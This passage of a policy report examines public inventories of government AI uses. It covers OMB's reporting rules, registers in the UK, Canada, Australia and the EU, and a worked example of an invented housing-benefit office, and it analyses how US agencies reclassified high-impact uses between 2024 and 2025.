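Linking each use to its decision entries solves most of this. Under each use, the office publishes one line per decision, with its class, what the AI produces, what a person does, how many cases there are a year and how to appeal. Staff have already recorded all of these details. The office should also report error rates on each line rather than for the use as a whole. A decision affected by two uses appears under both with the same decision number, so nobody counts it twice.

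### Identifiers that last

Without a lasting identifier, people outside an agency struggle to follow a use from one year to the next. The 2024 federal file had no column for identifiers, and 704 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 file lacked one. To link the two years, Das and colleagues scored pairs of entries on how similar their titles, descriptions and bureaus were, then reviewed the most likely pairs by hand. They accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use, with a score of 0.51, but rejected "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48. They matched 1,332 uses. About 800 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 remained unmatched, and agencies may have retired, renamed, merged or split them.

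OMB forbids agencies from reusing a retired use case's identifier but lets them delete the identifier column from their public inventories. Agencies should keep the column. The identifier should not contain a name, a bureau or a year, because all three can change. When the office splits or merges use cases, each new entry gets a new identifier and cites the old ones.

An identifier doesn't preserve what an entry used to contain. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including laboratory results, medications and social history, and named race or ethnicity among the model's features. It left those questions blank in its 2025 entry. Das and colleagues recommend keeping earlier answers and retired entries visible, with a log of changes to the questions. EPA does a little of this by dating the files in its *Artificial Intelligence Use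 Case Inventory* (2026). It first released the inventory on 10 February 2026, and the current spreadsheet is dated 4 May. A short list of changes between those dates would save readers from comparing the files line by line.

### OMB's guidance for the 2025 inventory

Like M-25-21, OMB's reporting guidance exempts defence and intelligence agencies. Any other agency that uses no AI must tell OMB and post a notice. Agencies leave out AI in national security systems and in most basic and applied research, but they must include research if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. Agencies that are unsure whether to report a use should include it.

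According to FedScoop, the original deadline for sending inventories to OMB, 4 November 2025, fell during the government shutdown. The published guidance gave agencies until 22 December to submit their inventories and until 28 January 2026 to post public versions. Bracken reports that the SBA posted its first inventory in March.

Every use has one of four stages:

- Pre-deployment: the agency is developing or buying the AI.
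- Pilot: the agency is trying it on a limited scale.
- Deployed: staff use it in the agency's work, or have authority to.
- Retired: the agency reported it the year before and has since stopped. It lists the use once more and can then drop it.

Since pilots count, the SBA's fraud pilot probably belonged in the inventory whether or not it was high-impact.

The stage and the impact classification determine which questions an agency has to answer:

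| Entries | What OMB asks |
|---|---|
| All, where the question applies (23 fields) | Identity: identifier, name, agency, bureau, contact, and whether to withhold the entry |
| | Status: stage, start date, and whether the use is high-impact |
| | Purpose: topic, type of AI, problem to solve, expected benefits and outputs |
| | Origin: supplier or in-house team, security authorisation, custom code, and a link to any open code |
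| | Data: description, link to any open data, personal information, privacy assessment, and demographic variables |
| Deployed high-impact uses only (9 fields) | Testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeals, and feedback from users and the public |

In 2024, OMB asked whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, but it no longer does. It asks about appeals only for deployed high-impact uses, so the public can't learn from the form how to challenge a held claim that the office has classed as significant. Agencies also don't have to answer any of the nine extra questions about a high-impact pilot, even if it recommends refusing real claims. An agency must justify rejecting a presumption of high impact, but it can otherwise answer "not high-impact" without giving a reason. The heating office can voluntarily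 fill all these gaps from its decision entries.

The number of entries in an inventory is a poor measure of how much AI a government uses. Government Executive (2026) reported that 56 agencies submitted 3,611 uses, a 105% increase on the 1,757 reported for 2024. The 2024 file that Das and colleagues used has 2,133 entries, which would make the increase 69%. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 uses were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government more than* (2026). NASA reported 425 uses, up about 2,260% in a year, which implies roughly 18 the year before. FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether the growth across government came from better reporting or from new uses. "It's probably both and also NASA," she said. The totals also depend on how agencies group their uses, since the heating office could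 report the same tool as one use or three.

As of early December 2026, OMB doesn't appear to have published guidance for the 2026 inventory, although agencies may have an internal version, as they did in June 2025. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) came out in August 2024. The law still requires an inventory every year, but the questions may change again. The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. An office that keeps its answers in its own decision inventory can export them to the next form and keep the answers to questions OMB has dropped.

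### Common commercial products

OMB lists twenty everyday uses, such as transcribing meetings or summarising long reports, and an agency only has to certify which of them it has. EPA therefore publishes two lists, and so does the Federal Reserve in its *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026).

This is a sensible way to save work, because an agency with 5,000 staff using the same writing assistant would gain little from an entry for each office. But it leaves the public with almost no information about the most widely used tools. In the 2025 file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, and OMB asked nothing about the data those uses involve or how staff check the output. The format also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long documents rose from 39.0% to 86.7% in a year. Das and colleagues think some of this rise probably comes from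 the new form, where a single yes covers the whole agency.

A common task can also affect a serious decision. Using Copilot to summarise a claimant's file looks much like using it to summarise a long report, but if an official relies on the summary to refuse the allowance, the use may be high-impact and need its own entry. Before it certifies a task, the office should search its decision inventory for the product's name and write an individual entry wherever the product affects a significant or high-impact decision.

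### Public records in other countries

Other governments ask for different things:

| Record | About the decision | About appeals | About the reasons for a classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory, 2025 | The system's outputs | Whether a process exists, for deployed high-impact uses | A justification if the agency rejects a presumption |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | How the tool fits into the decision, and what people review | How someone can appeal or ask for a review | None, because the standard has no impact classes |
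| Canada's AI register | The system's capabilities and results | No field | No field |
| Australia's transparency statements | Whether the agency uses AI for decisions, and how it may affect the public | No set topic | No set topic |
| EU database of high-risk systems | The system's intended purpose and how it works | No separate field | For exempted systems, the exemption and a summary of the grounds |

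The British standard is the closest to a decision inventory. Central government departments publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The record must describe what information the tool gives officials, what officials decide themselves and what training they receive. But if a department concludes that a tool has no significant influence on decisions, it may publish nothing, leaving outsiders unable to check its reasoning.

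The EU's database covers those reasons best. Under the AI Act, a provider that relies on one of the Article 6(3) exemptions must still register the system and summarise its grounds. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping this duty, so an agency should check the consolidated text. Public authorities also register their own use of high-risk systems, with a summary of their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. That summary may mention how people can complain. Because the database lists systems rather than decisions, an authority that uses one system for ten decisions need not list all ten.

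The American and British records are unusual in including questions about appeals. Das and colleagues cite a comparison across 72 countries, which found that registers mostly share the same descriptive fields but rarely include questions about appeals, risks or external evaluation.

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono et al., 2026) analyses all 409 systems in it, from 42 organisations. Most of the systems (86%) are intended for government staff, and about a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses. The entries describe what the software can do and how much time it will save, but seldom how staff interpret its output, what training they have or how often it is wrong. For example, a border agency tool called SSAName3 draws on 28 banks of personal data and flags travellers, but the register contains almost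 nothing about what an officer does with a flag.

Canada has more than 200 departments and agencies, and a reader can't tell whether those missing from the register use no AI or have not reported it. The American rule that agencies with no AI uses post a notice would settle that. The register also does not name Chinook, the immigration department's tool for processing visa applications. This may be because the department has said that Chinook contains no AI, but applicants who have heard of the tool will look for it by name.

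*Bureaucratic Silences* relies on the researchers' reading of the entries and can't establish how departments use the systems. Its criticism would matter less if each entry linked to a full impact assessment, but the researchers found few completed assessments. They also cite a separate count of 303 automated tools in Canada, only 4% of which had a published government assessment. A second edition of the register is due by the end of 2026.

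Australia asks each agency for one public statement about all its AI. The policy, as revised in December 2025, also calls for an unpublished internal register of the more consequential uses, with an accountable owner for each. In the public statement, agencies choose from the Digital Transformation Agency's seven patterns of use (including decision-making and administrative action) and six domains (including service delivery). An agency that selects the decision-making pattern discloses that AI affects some decision without identifying which one.

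In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025 and found AI transparency statements for 101 of them. They counted only pages with a recognisable title, so they may have missed a few. The median statement was 498 words long and required a college-level reading ability. All 101 discussed compliance with regulations, 74% covered effects on the public, and only 41% defined AI.

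The statements also averaged 1.55 out of 4 for plain language, as scored by an AI model. An expert checked ten of the scores. Fifty other government documents averaged only 1.84, which means much of the problem is common to government writing.

The content matters more to someone whose claim an agency has refused. Services Australia, the welfare agency, stated that it does not use AI to process claims and that people make the final decisions. Pan and colleagues found such assurances across social services, usually without details such as review procedures or how often staff intervene. The tax office's statement explicitly excluded analytics based on fixed rules, which could include systems that cost people money. Some small agencies referred readers to the larger department that runs their computers, whose statement may not describe the small agency's decisions. A few hundred words may be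 enough for an agency with one or two tools, but a large benefits agency needs an entry for each use.

### Withholding information

Governments have good reasons to withhold some details. OMB allows this when publication would conflict with the law or government-wide policy, including the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must publish the rest. It may not withhold a use case on the grounds that the public never deals with the system, or to hide inefficiency, legal violations or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment.

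For the heating office, the line could run roughly like this:

| Reason | What the office can withhold | What it can usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Network details and known weaknesses | The tool's purpose, decisions and impact class |
| Law enforcement | The signs that trigger a fraud check | That AI flags claims, what happens next, and how to appeal |
| Commercial confidentiality | The supplier's code and model design | The supplier's name, the outputs, and error rates from the office's own tests |

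The office should settle the last row in its contracts, because a supplier has less reason to agree once it has made the sale.

OMB does not require agencies to mark the place where they have removed an entry, so a reader can't distinguish a secret use from one that does not exist. The heating office could publish a notice in its place:

> H-07 is a high-impact use case that checks claims for fraud. The office has withheld the warning signs the tool looks for, because publishing them would help people avoid detection. The chief AI officer approved this in March 2026 and will review it in March 2027. Claimants can appeal against any refusal that follows.

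If even the existence of a use is sensitive, the office can publish the number of withheld uses in each class. Similarly, OMB already requires agencies that have waived safeguards for withheld uses to publish the number of such uses and the number of requirements waived for each. If a count of one would reveal too much, the parent department can publish a combined total.

Someone outside the office should still see the full entry. Civilian agencies report to OMB the uses they withhold from the public. The EU keeps entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure part of its database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read.

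Individual missing answers need labels too. A blank may mean that the agency withheld the answer, has not finished it, did not have to give it or forgot it. In their US study, Das and colleagues recommend that public files distinguish these cases. The heating office can do this with four labels: "withheld by law", "answer pending", "does not apply" and "no longer required".

### Whether to publish low-impact uses

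The main argument for publishing low-impact uses is that outsiders can then challenge how they were classified. If an agency published only its high-impact uses, the public would not see any that it had wrongly classified as low-impact. A complete list also helps other offices avoid duplicating work, which Canada's government presented as one purpose of its register.

The argument against is the burden on readers as well as staff. Someone looking for the tools that decide benefit claims has to find them among thousands of entries on chatbots and data analysis.

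A short form for routine uses reduces the burden on both the office and readers. The office can publish each use's identifier, name, purpose, affected decisions and impact class, with one sentence explaining the class. If 90 of an agency's 100 uses are routine, short entries for them would take 30 hours at 20 minutes each, while full entries would take 540 hours at six hours each. The agency can list the high-impact uses first and let readers filter the rest. Even the short form should include the affected decisions and the reason for the class, because outsiders need both to notice when a use labeled routine affects who gets paid.

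## A worked example: a housing benefit office

A larger office, invented along with its law and figures, shows how these steps fit together. It pays housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. It receives 120,000 applications a year, grants 102,000 and refuses 18,000. The law sets a fixed income limit but lets an official pay a household above the limit in a case of exceptional hardship. A regulation allows software to grant a claim that meets every condition, but nothing allows software to refuse a claim.

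The office uses AI in eight decisions. The data column shows only the confidentiality rating, although the full entries also rate integrity and availability.

| Decision | AI role | Impact class | Data sensitivity | Legal code | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Route a form | Assigns it to a team | Routine | High, because some forms give the address of a women's refuge | May automate | Acts alone; a clerk checks 200 forms a week |
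| 2. Request a missing document | Finds the gap and writes to the claimant | Significant | Moderate | May automate | Two requests per claim, from a fixed list; a clerk takes over after ten days |
| 3. Choose a fast or full check | Predicts which claims contain mistakes | High-impact | Moderate | May automate | Sends claims to the fast check alone; an official approves every full check |
| 4. Read income from payslips | Extracts the pay and works out weekly income | High-impact | Moderate | May automate | Enters the figure; an official compares it with the payslip before any refusal |
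| 5. Grant | Checks the conditions and issues the award | High-impact | Moderate | May automate | Grants up to $150 a week; an official decides larger awards |
| 6. Refuse | Recommends a refusal, with reasons | High-impact | Moderate | May recommend only | An official decides after a 20-minute review |
| 7. Flag suspected fraud | Sends the claim to an investigator | High-impact | High | May recommend only | 85 flags a week; only an investigator can hold up payment |
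| 8. Recover an overpayment | Calculates the debt and drafts a notice | High-impact | Moderate | May recommend only | An official finds the cause, then decides whether to recover |

Six of the eight decisions are high-impact, as expected in an office whose mistakes can cost people their homes. Managers therefore can't use the class alone to decide which tool to examine first. Grants are a written exception to the office's rule that an official makes every high-impact decision, and the $150 cap limits what a household might have to repay.

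The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list housing benefits among the benefits that the AI Act covers. Under the draft, a tool that only determines who should assess an application is not high-risk, which fits the office's view of routing. A tool that grants benefits is high-risk, even though the outcome is favourable. The Commission notes that its examples are not exhaustive and may change. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the checks start for organisations that use high-risk systems.

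### A fraud flag that only delays payment

Suppose 2% of applications are fraudulent, and the tool detects 80% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,920 | 5,880 | 7,800 |
| Not flagged | 480 | 111,720 | 112,200 |
| **Total** | **2,400** | **117,600** | **120,000** |

Only 1,920 of the 7,800 flags, about 25%, are correct. The tool still helps investigators, since a flagged claim is about twelve times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim. But three out of four flagged households have done nothing wrong. The supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 94.7%, although a tool that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate.

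Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has had similar results. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that two-thirds of the Housing Benefit claims DWP's system had marked as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. The system looked for both fraud and error. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 15 in 100 Housing Benefit claims are overpaid because of one or the other. If the rate was similar when the system was in use, a flagged claim was only about twice as likely to be wrong as the average claim.

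A manager at the invented office could argue that a flag is only a significant decision, because it isn't a refusal and the household gets its money, including arrears, once an investigator clears the claim. The argument is fair if the investigator finishes before the rent is due. After that, arrears can't undo an eviction notice or the interest on a loan the household took out to pay its landlord.

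How long a household waits depends mainly on staffing. If each flag takes an hour to investigate, three investigators working 1,500 hours a year each can handle 4,500 flags. The other 3,300 join a queue, and a household flagged at the end of the year would wait almost nine months. Real delays have lasted longer. *Risky business* (Stevens, 2022) quotes a British MP who had heard from 29 constituents whose Universal Credit payments DWP had suspended, in the worst case for 11 months.

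The office should therefore class the flag as high-impact. The European Commission treats a very similar tool as high-risk because its flags determine which applications face further scrutiny, delay or suspension, even though a case handler then takes over. The American presumption about fraud detection supports the same classification. It applies only if the flag is a principal basis for an action, and if nobody looks at the claim until an investigator reaches it, the flag is the only basis for the delay.

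The office could reduce the harm by paying flagged households while it investigates, if the law permits interim payments. At $100 a week per household for four weeks, it would pay $768,000 on fraudulent claims and recover some of that later. Withholding the money would delay a total of $2.35 million in payments to 5,880 honest households. Managers may also overestimate how much the flags save. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP's model for Universal Credit advances directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected.

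Interim payments would not lower the class, because an investigator could still stop the money after a flag. This is the full envelope, assuming that the law does permit them:

| Part | Limits for fraud flags |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Flag a claim and list the facts that need explaining |
| Forbidden actions | Delay, reduce or refuse a payment; send the flag to another agency |
| Data and tools | The claim, its documents and earlier claims from the same address, on the investigators' own system; no medical letters |
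| Amount and volume | 85 flags a week, starting with the strongest |
| Approvals | An investigator, before the office holds up any payment |
| Escalation | Households facing eviction go to a senior investigator the same day |
| Stop conditions | Fewer than one flag in five proves right over a month, or any flag waits more than ten working days |
| Expiry | After six months, or when the office changes the data that the tool receives |

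The cap of 85 matches what three investigators can handle. The office will miss some fraud that the tool could have found, but it will avoid leaving thousands of people under suspicion. The first stop condition is loose enough that a tool that is right 25% of the time would breach it by chance only about once every six years. When the tool stops, flags that no investigator has opened should lapse.

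### A payslip error inside a correct calculation

A mistake in reading a payslip, which looks like data entry, can make a household lose its benefit even if every later step is correct. Suppose a cleaner earns $640 a fortnight, or $320 a week, and the weekly limit is $450. The tool takes the payslip for a weekly one and enters $640. The office's software then recommends a refusal, and an official who compares $640 with the limit finds nothing wrong.

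If 60,000 applications a year include payslips and the tool misreads 1% of them, it makes 600 errors. Perhaps 200 of those put an eligible household over the limit. Nobody would notice them among 18,000 refusals. Because the tool's reading of a payslip can determine a refusal, the office gives that reading the same impact class as the refusal.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the American decision to take ACF Horizons out of the high-impact category. FedScoop reported that HHS did this partly because the tool only extracts data from notices. Under the European Commission's similar draft exemption, a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision can stay out of the high-risk category only if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. The payslip tool might qualify on the same condition, although working out a weekly income goes a little further than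 summarising. Either way, the office should keep its own high-impact class, because a misread payslip does the same damage however the law classifies the tool.

Errors in the other direction lead to overpayments. DWP estimates that 0.9% of Housing Benefit spending is overpaid because of mistakes or fraud about earnings, but the share due to officials' own errors rounds to zero. A payslip tool could therefore create a kind of overpayment that British officials rarely cause, so the envelope for recovering overpayments requires an official to find the cause first. A family that sent in the right payslip should not get a demand for money because the office's software misread it.

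Comparing the tool's figure with the income the claimant wrote on the form would catch many of these errors. If the two differ by more than 10%, the system can send the claim to a clerk.

### How the choice of check affects the outcome

The fast check takes two days and uses the documents already in the file. The full check takes five weeks, and the claimant has to supply bank statements and a letter from the landlord. The tool picks 30,000 claims a year for the full check, and the other 90,000 get the fast check. The office refuses 42% of the claims that get the full check (12,600) and 6% of those that get the fast check (5,400).

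The tool is designed to pick weaker claims for the full check, so this gap could exist even if the check itself had no effect on the outcome. To measure that effect, the office could take 2,000 claims that the tool has picked for the full check and give a random half the fast one instead. Suppose it then refuses 42% after the full check and 30% after the fast one. Across 30,000 claims a year, that difference of 12 percentage points would amount to about 3,600 refusals, or between 2,300 and 4,900 after allowing for chance.

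Many of those refusals may be right, because bank statements reveal income that a payslip doesn't. Others happen because a landlord won't write a letter. The official who decides the claim sees only the file from the check, and can't tell that the other check would have led to a grant.

This matters for a trial in Britain. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, and that DWP says staff will make all the decisions. That assurance is useful, but picking a claim for review is itself a decision that affects the claimant. Similarly, the European Commission would class a tool as high-risk if it assesses whether a healthcare application needs an in-depth examination, even if a case handler decides whether to send the application on.

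The office can keep the tool even though the choice is classed as high-impact. The office can't give every claim a five-week check, and officials who chose by instinct might choose worse. An official can approve each full check in about three minutes, which adds up to 1,500 hours a year, or one post. The office should also give a full check to a random 1% of the claims in the fast group, about 900 a year. Otherwise it will find mistakes only in the claims the tool selects for full checks.

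### Reviewing 18,000 refusals

At 20 minutes each, 18,000 refusals take 6,000 hours a year to review, which is the work of four officials with 1,500 hours each. A finance director may well ask why an official needs 20 minutes when the software has already written out its reasons. The time might divide like this:

- 6 minutes to compare the income figure with the payslip
- 4 minutes to check the rent and who lives in the home
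- 5 minutes to consider hardship
- 5 minutes to write the reasons

OPM likewise expects hiring officials to check the supporting data as well as the reasoning. In five minutes, a reviewer would probably check only the reasoning and so approve the refusal of the cleaner's claim.

The office can measure the difference by adding made-up claims with known errors to the officials' queue. Suppose officials catch 45 of 50 misread payslips in a 20-minute review, but only 20 of 50 in a five-minute one. Of the 200 wrong refusals that misread payslips would cause, 20 would get past the longer review and 120 past the shorter one. Cutting the review to five minutes would save 4,500 hours, or three posts, and lead the office to wrongly refuse another 100 households a year.

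If the office can afford only two reviewers, it should have the tool recommend 9,000 refusals instead of 18,000, and leave the rest to its ordinary assessors. Reviewing refusals and approving full checks together take five posts, and the office should subtract these from any savings it expects from the tools.

### What the public would see

Suppose the office reports on the American form. It groups the eight decisions into five entries:

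| Entry | Decisions | Class |
|---|---|---|
| U-01: routing forms | 1 | Routine |
| U-02: collecting missing documents | 2 | Significant |
| U-03: assessing claims | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | High-impact |
| U-04: detecting fraud | 7 | High-impact |
| U-05: recovering overpayments | 8 | High-impact |

A claimant who looked up these entries would learn much more if the office also published a line for each decision:

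| Claimant's question | OMB's form alone | With a line for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI help to refuse claims? | Yes, if the office describes the tool's outputs fully | Yes, and an official decides every refusal |
| Did AI put me through the full check? | Probably no answer, because this is one of four decisions in U-03 | AI picks the claims, and an official approves each one |
| How often are fraud flags wrong? | No answer | About three times in four |
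| Does the tool use my age or ethnicity? | Yes or no | The same |
| How do I appeal against a refusal? | Only whether there is a process | The tribunal and the deadline |
| What makes the tool flag a claim? | No answer | The office withholds the warning signs |

The answer about ethnicity could mislead. OMB asks which demographic variables a model explicitly uses, so an office could truthfully answer "none" for a tool that relied on postcodes in a segregated city. The office should add a sentence about any data that closely track a protected group.

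Even if the office withholds the warning signs from the public, the investigator can still tell a flagged household which facts need explaining, such as a second tenant at the address. The office can also publish the cap of 85 flags a week, because knowing the cap would not help anyone avoid being flagged.

### Changing one fact

Two changes could affect the refusals. Lawmakers might abolish the hardship exception and let software refuse any household over the income limit. Or the law might stay the same while a supplier's update switches on a setting that sends refusals automatically. The row would change like this:

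| | Now | New law | Supplier's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI role | Recommends | Recommends | Sends the refusal |
| Impact class | High-impact | High-impact | High-impact |
| Data sensitivity | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Legal code | May recommend only | May automate | May recommend only |
| Envelope | An official decides after 20 minutes | An official decides after 15 minutes | The tool has broken its envelope, and the office switches it off |

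The new law would permit more automation, but a refusal would be as serious as before, so by default an official would still decide. Reviewers would no longer have to consider hardship, so each review would take 15 minutes. Reviews would take 4,500 hours a year in total, and the office would need three reviewers instead of four.

If a minister asks why the office isn't using its new power, it can point to the misread payslips, because without a review all 200 would end in a wrong refusal. The office could start by using the power only for households that state an income above the limit on their own forms, where the tool has no payslip to misread. But it should first give them two weeks to correct the figure, since some people will have written their monthly pay in the box for weekly pay.

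The supplier's update is more dangerous, because the law hasn't changed and staff may not notice anything new. The office refuses about 350 claims a week, so if the setting ran for two weeks before anyone noticed, about 700 households would receive refusals that no official had made. The office would have to tell them their claims were still open and have officials decide those claims, which would take about 233 hours. Denying the tool's account permission to send letters would have prevented this. The update would also be a "significant modification", which OMB defines as one that alters an AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading.

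## How agencies' classifications have held up

US federal agencies classified many of the same AI uses in both their 2024 and 2025 inventories, under two definitions that cover largely the same AI. If the first classifications were sound, most uses should have kept the same classification, and agencies should have been able to explain the exceptions. Das and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by tracking individual uses across the two inventories. Auditors have also examined several agencies from the inside and found problems that comparing public files could not reveal.

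### What happened to 272 serious uses

The federal inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Agencies did not report impact classes in 2023, so reclassifications can be identified only by comparing the 2024 and 2025 inventories.

The researchers linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025. Of these, 1,162 had matching titles within the same agency, or one long title that began with the other. One researcher read 186 pairs with high similarity scores, and the remaining 170 links came from those pairs. Titles carried 72% of the weight in the score.

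The links seem fairly reliable. The researchers followed 150 uses through all three years and compared the results with a separate, direct match between 2023 and 2025. The two methods agreed on 143 uses and conflicted on one, while the other six had no direct match.

In 2024, agencies had rated 272 of the 1,332 linked uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. A year later, they classified them like this:

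| Rating in 2024 | Uses | High-impact | Presumed high-impact, but exempted | Not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 |
| Safety-impacting | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 |
| **Total** | **272** | **228** | **16** | **28** |

Agencies kept 84% of these uses in the top class and moved 44 out of it. They removed uses with a single label more often (30 of 119, or 25%) than uses with both (14 of 153, or 9%). Only 13 of the 1,045 linked uses that agencies had rated as neither in 2024 became high-impact.

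The 84% may be too high, because the matching could have missed uses that agencies renamed or heavily rewrote. FedScoop reported that about 16% of federal uses had one of the two labels in 2024, which would be roughly 340 of the 2,133 entries. About 70 of those therefore have no match in 2025. Agencies may have retired many of them, but some could continue under another name and in a lower class.

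### The reasons agencies gave

Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses that they moved straight to "not high-impact", and the rules did not require one. The 18 include every use that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) moved in this way.

Agencies had to justify exempting a use that they presumed to be high-impact. The 2025 inventory has 110 exempted entries, including many that are new or had a lower rating in 2024. Agencies gave a justification for 109 of them, but Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its exempted entries, only restating the definition of high-impact AI and denying that the tool meets it. One of the 32 is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool for searching records about people. The department moved it from rights-impacting in 2024 to exempt in 2025, though it described the tool's outputs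 identically in both years. The department had left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024, and after the change it no longer had to answer.

The Justice Department's sentence would apply to any tool, so a reader can't tell whether anyone examined Accurint. Repetition alone doesn't prove carelessness, since an agency with 32 similar search tools could honestly give the same reason for each.

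Other agencies gave reasons related to the tool. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote that officers may use one tool's matches only as investigative leads. That is relevant, although a lead can determine whom officers investigate. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) argued that travellers can choose whether to use facial matching at airline check-in. That makes the tool less of an imposition but doesn't show what happens after a false match. In several entries, the Department of Energy wrote that it had not yet determined the impact. That can't justify an exemption, because a presumption holds until an official shows that the tool doesn't meet the definition.

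### Similar tools in different classes

The PATTERN tool scores how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend. The Justice Department listed it twice in 2024 and rated both entries as rights-impacting. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs classified its entry as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not, although both entries describe the output as risk scores. Two offices can classify the same score differently if they use it for different decisions, but the Bureau of Prisons runs the prisons, so its use should if anything be the more serious one.

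VA did something similar with two ultrasound products from the same range, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95. In 2024 it rated both as rights- and safety-impacting. In 2025 it reported the same output for both but kept only the Vivid iq in the top class. VA did not explain the difference.

The inconsistency is larger between departments. According to FedScoop, high-impact uses make up 59% of VA's 2025 inventory, 36% of the Justice Department's and 23% of DHS's. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reported two high-impact uses among nearly 450, and NASA reported one among 425. Much of this could reflect real differences, since VA lists many medical devices and NASA does a lot of research. HHS's low count is harder to explain because health, safety and public benefits are its main work.

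HHS also removed from the top class every use that can still be identified from its 2024 list of serious uses. These include ACF Horizons and a planned tool that would read nursing scholarship applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". In 2025 HHS did not even presume that the scholarship tool was high-impact. This may be because the current list of presumptions leaves out most education systems, but the definition of high-impact still covers access to education and other programs. An applicant whose essay gets a low first score may well lose the scholarship. HHS has not yet deployed the tool, so it has time to reconsider.

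### Blank answers about high-impact uses

A correct class protects people only if the agency then does the work the class requires. In the 2025 files, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of their deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9%. VA accounted for 94 of these. Agencies reported having established operator training for only 18.1% of deployed high-impact uses. The Justice Department answered that all its training was in progress, and VA left every answer blank.

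Some agencies left questions blank in 2025 that they had answered in 2024. Only 26 linked uses had to report on an impact assessment in both years, and nine of those had an answer in 2024 but not in 2025. Whether answers appeared or disappeared depended more on the agency than on the tool. For four questions that applied in both years, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the new answers, and VA accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

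These figures describe the files as they stood in April 2026, around the deadline for the minimum practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that VA later completed all nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. Many of VA's blanks were therefore unfinished paperwork, and the 44.9% is out of date. It is still troubling that VA was using tools on patients, including some that help doctors review breast exams, before it had told the public what could go wrong.

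### Why classifications go wrong

The public record and the audits point to six causes, which often occur together.

The most obvious problem is a narrow reading of the definition. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that HHS and DHS appear to use the phrase "a principal basis" to exclude uses that are presumed to be high-impact. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* had made a similar criticism of DHS's 2024 inventory.

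California is an example of a very narrow reading. A 2023 state law requires an annual inventory of "high-risk" automated systems, defined as those that assist or replace officials' discretionary decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state surveyed nearly 200 agencies and other bodies, and none reported any such systems. Yet California was using algorithms to predict whether prisoners would commit more crimes, and it had used predictive technology to deny unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. The law covers systems that only assist an official, so these systems were not exempt just because a person made the final decision.

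A year later, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) listed eight systems from four agencies: six in use, one in development and one discontinued trial. Three assess the rehabilitation needs of prisoners or others, three are for education, one detects fraud in unemployment insurance, and one analyses images of cannabis packaging. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) noted that the state had failed to report some of these systems the year before, so the earlier count of zero was already wrong when it was reported. The new total may still be too low, because six other agencies reported systems and then withdrew them after deciding that they did not meet the definition.

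Agencies also have an incentive to avoid the top class, because it brings testing, impact assessments and public questions. They moved several uses out of it around the April deadline. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, two versions of Microsoft Copilot at a national laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July CBP lowered the class of an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took a tool that reads licence plates, in operation since September 2025, and moved it from "deployed" back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the minimum practices. ICE removed its answers too.

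The timing doesn't prove that agencies were avoiding work, because a deadline also makes staff look properly at entries they had filled in quickly. A general writing assistant probably never belonged in the top class. The licence-plate tool is a more suspicious case. ICE did not explain how a tool that had been running for about ten months had become a pilot, which has to be limited in scale and duration.

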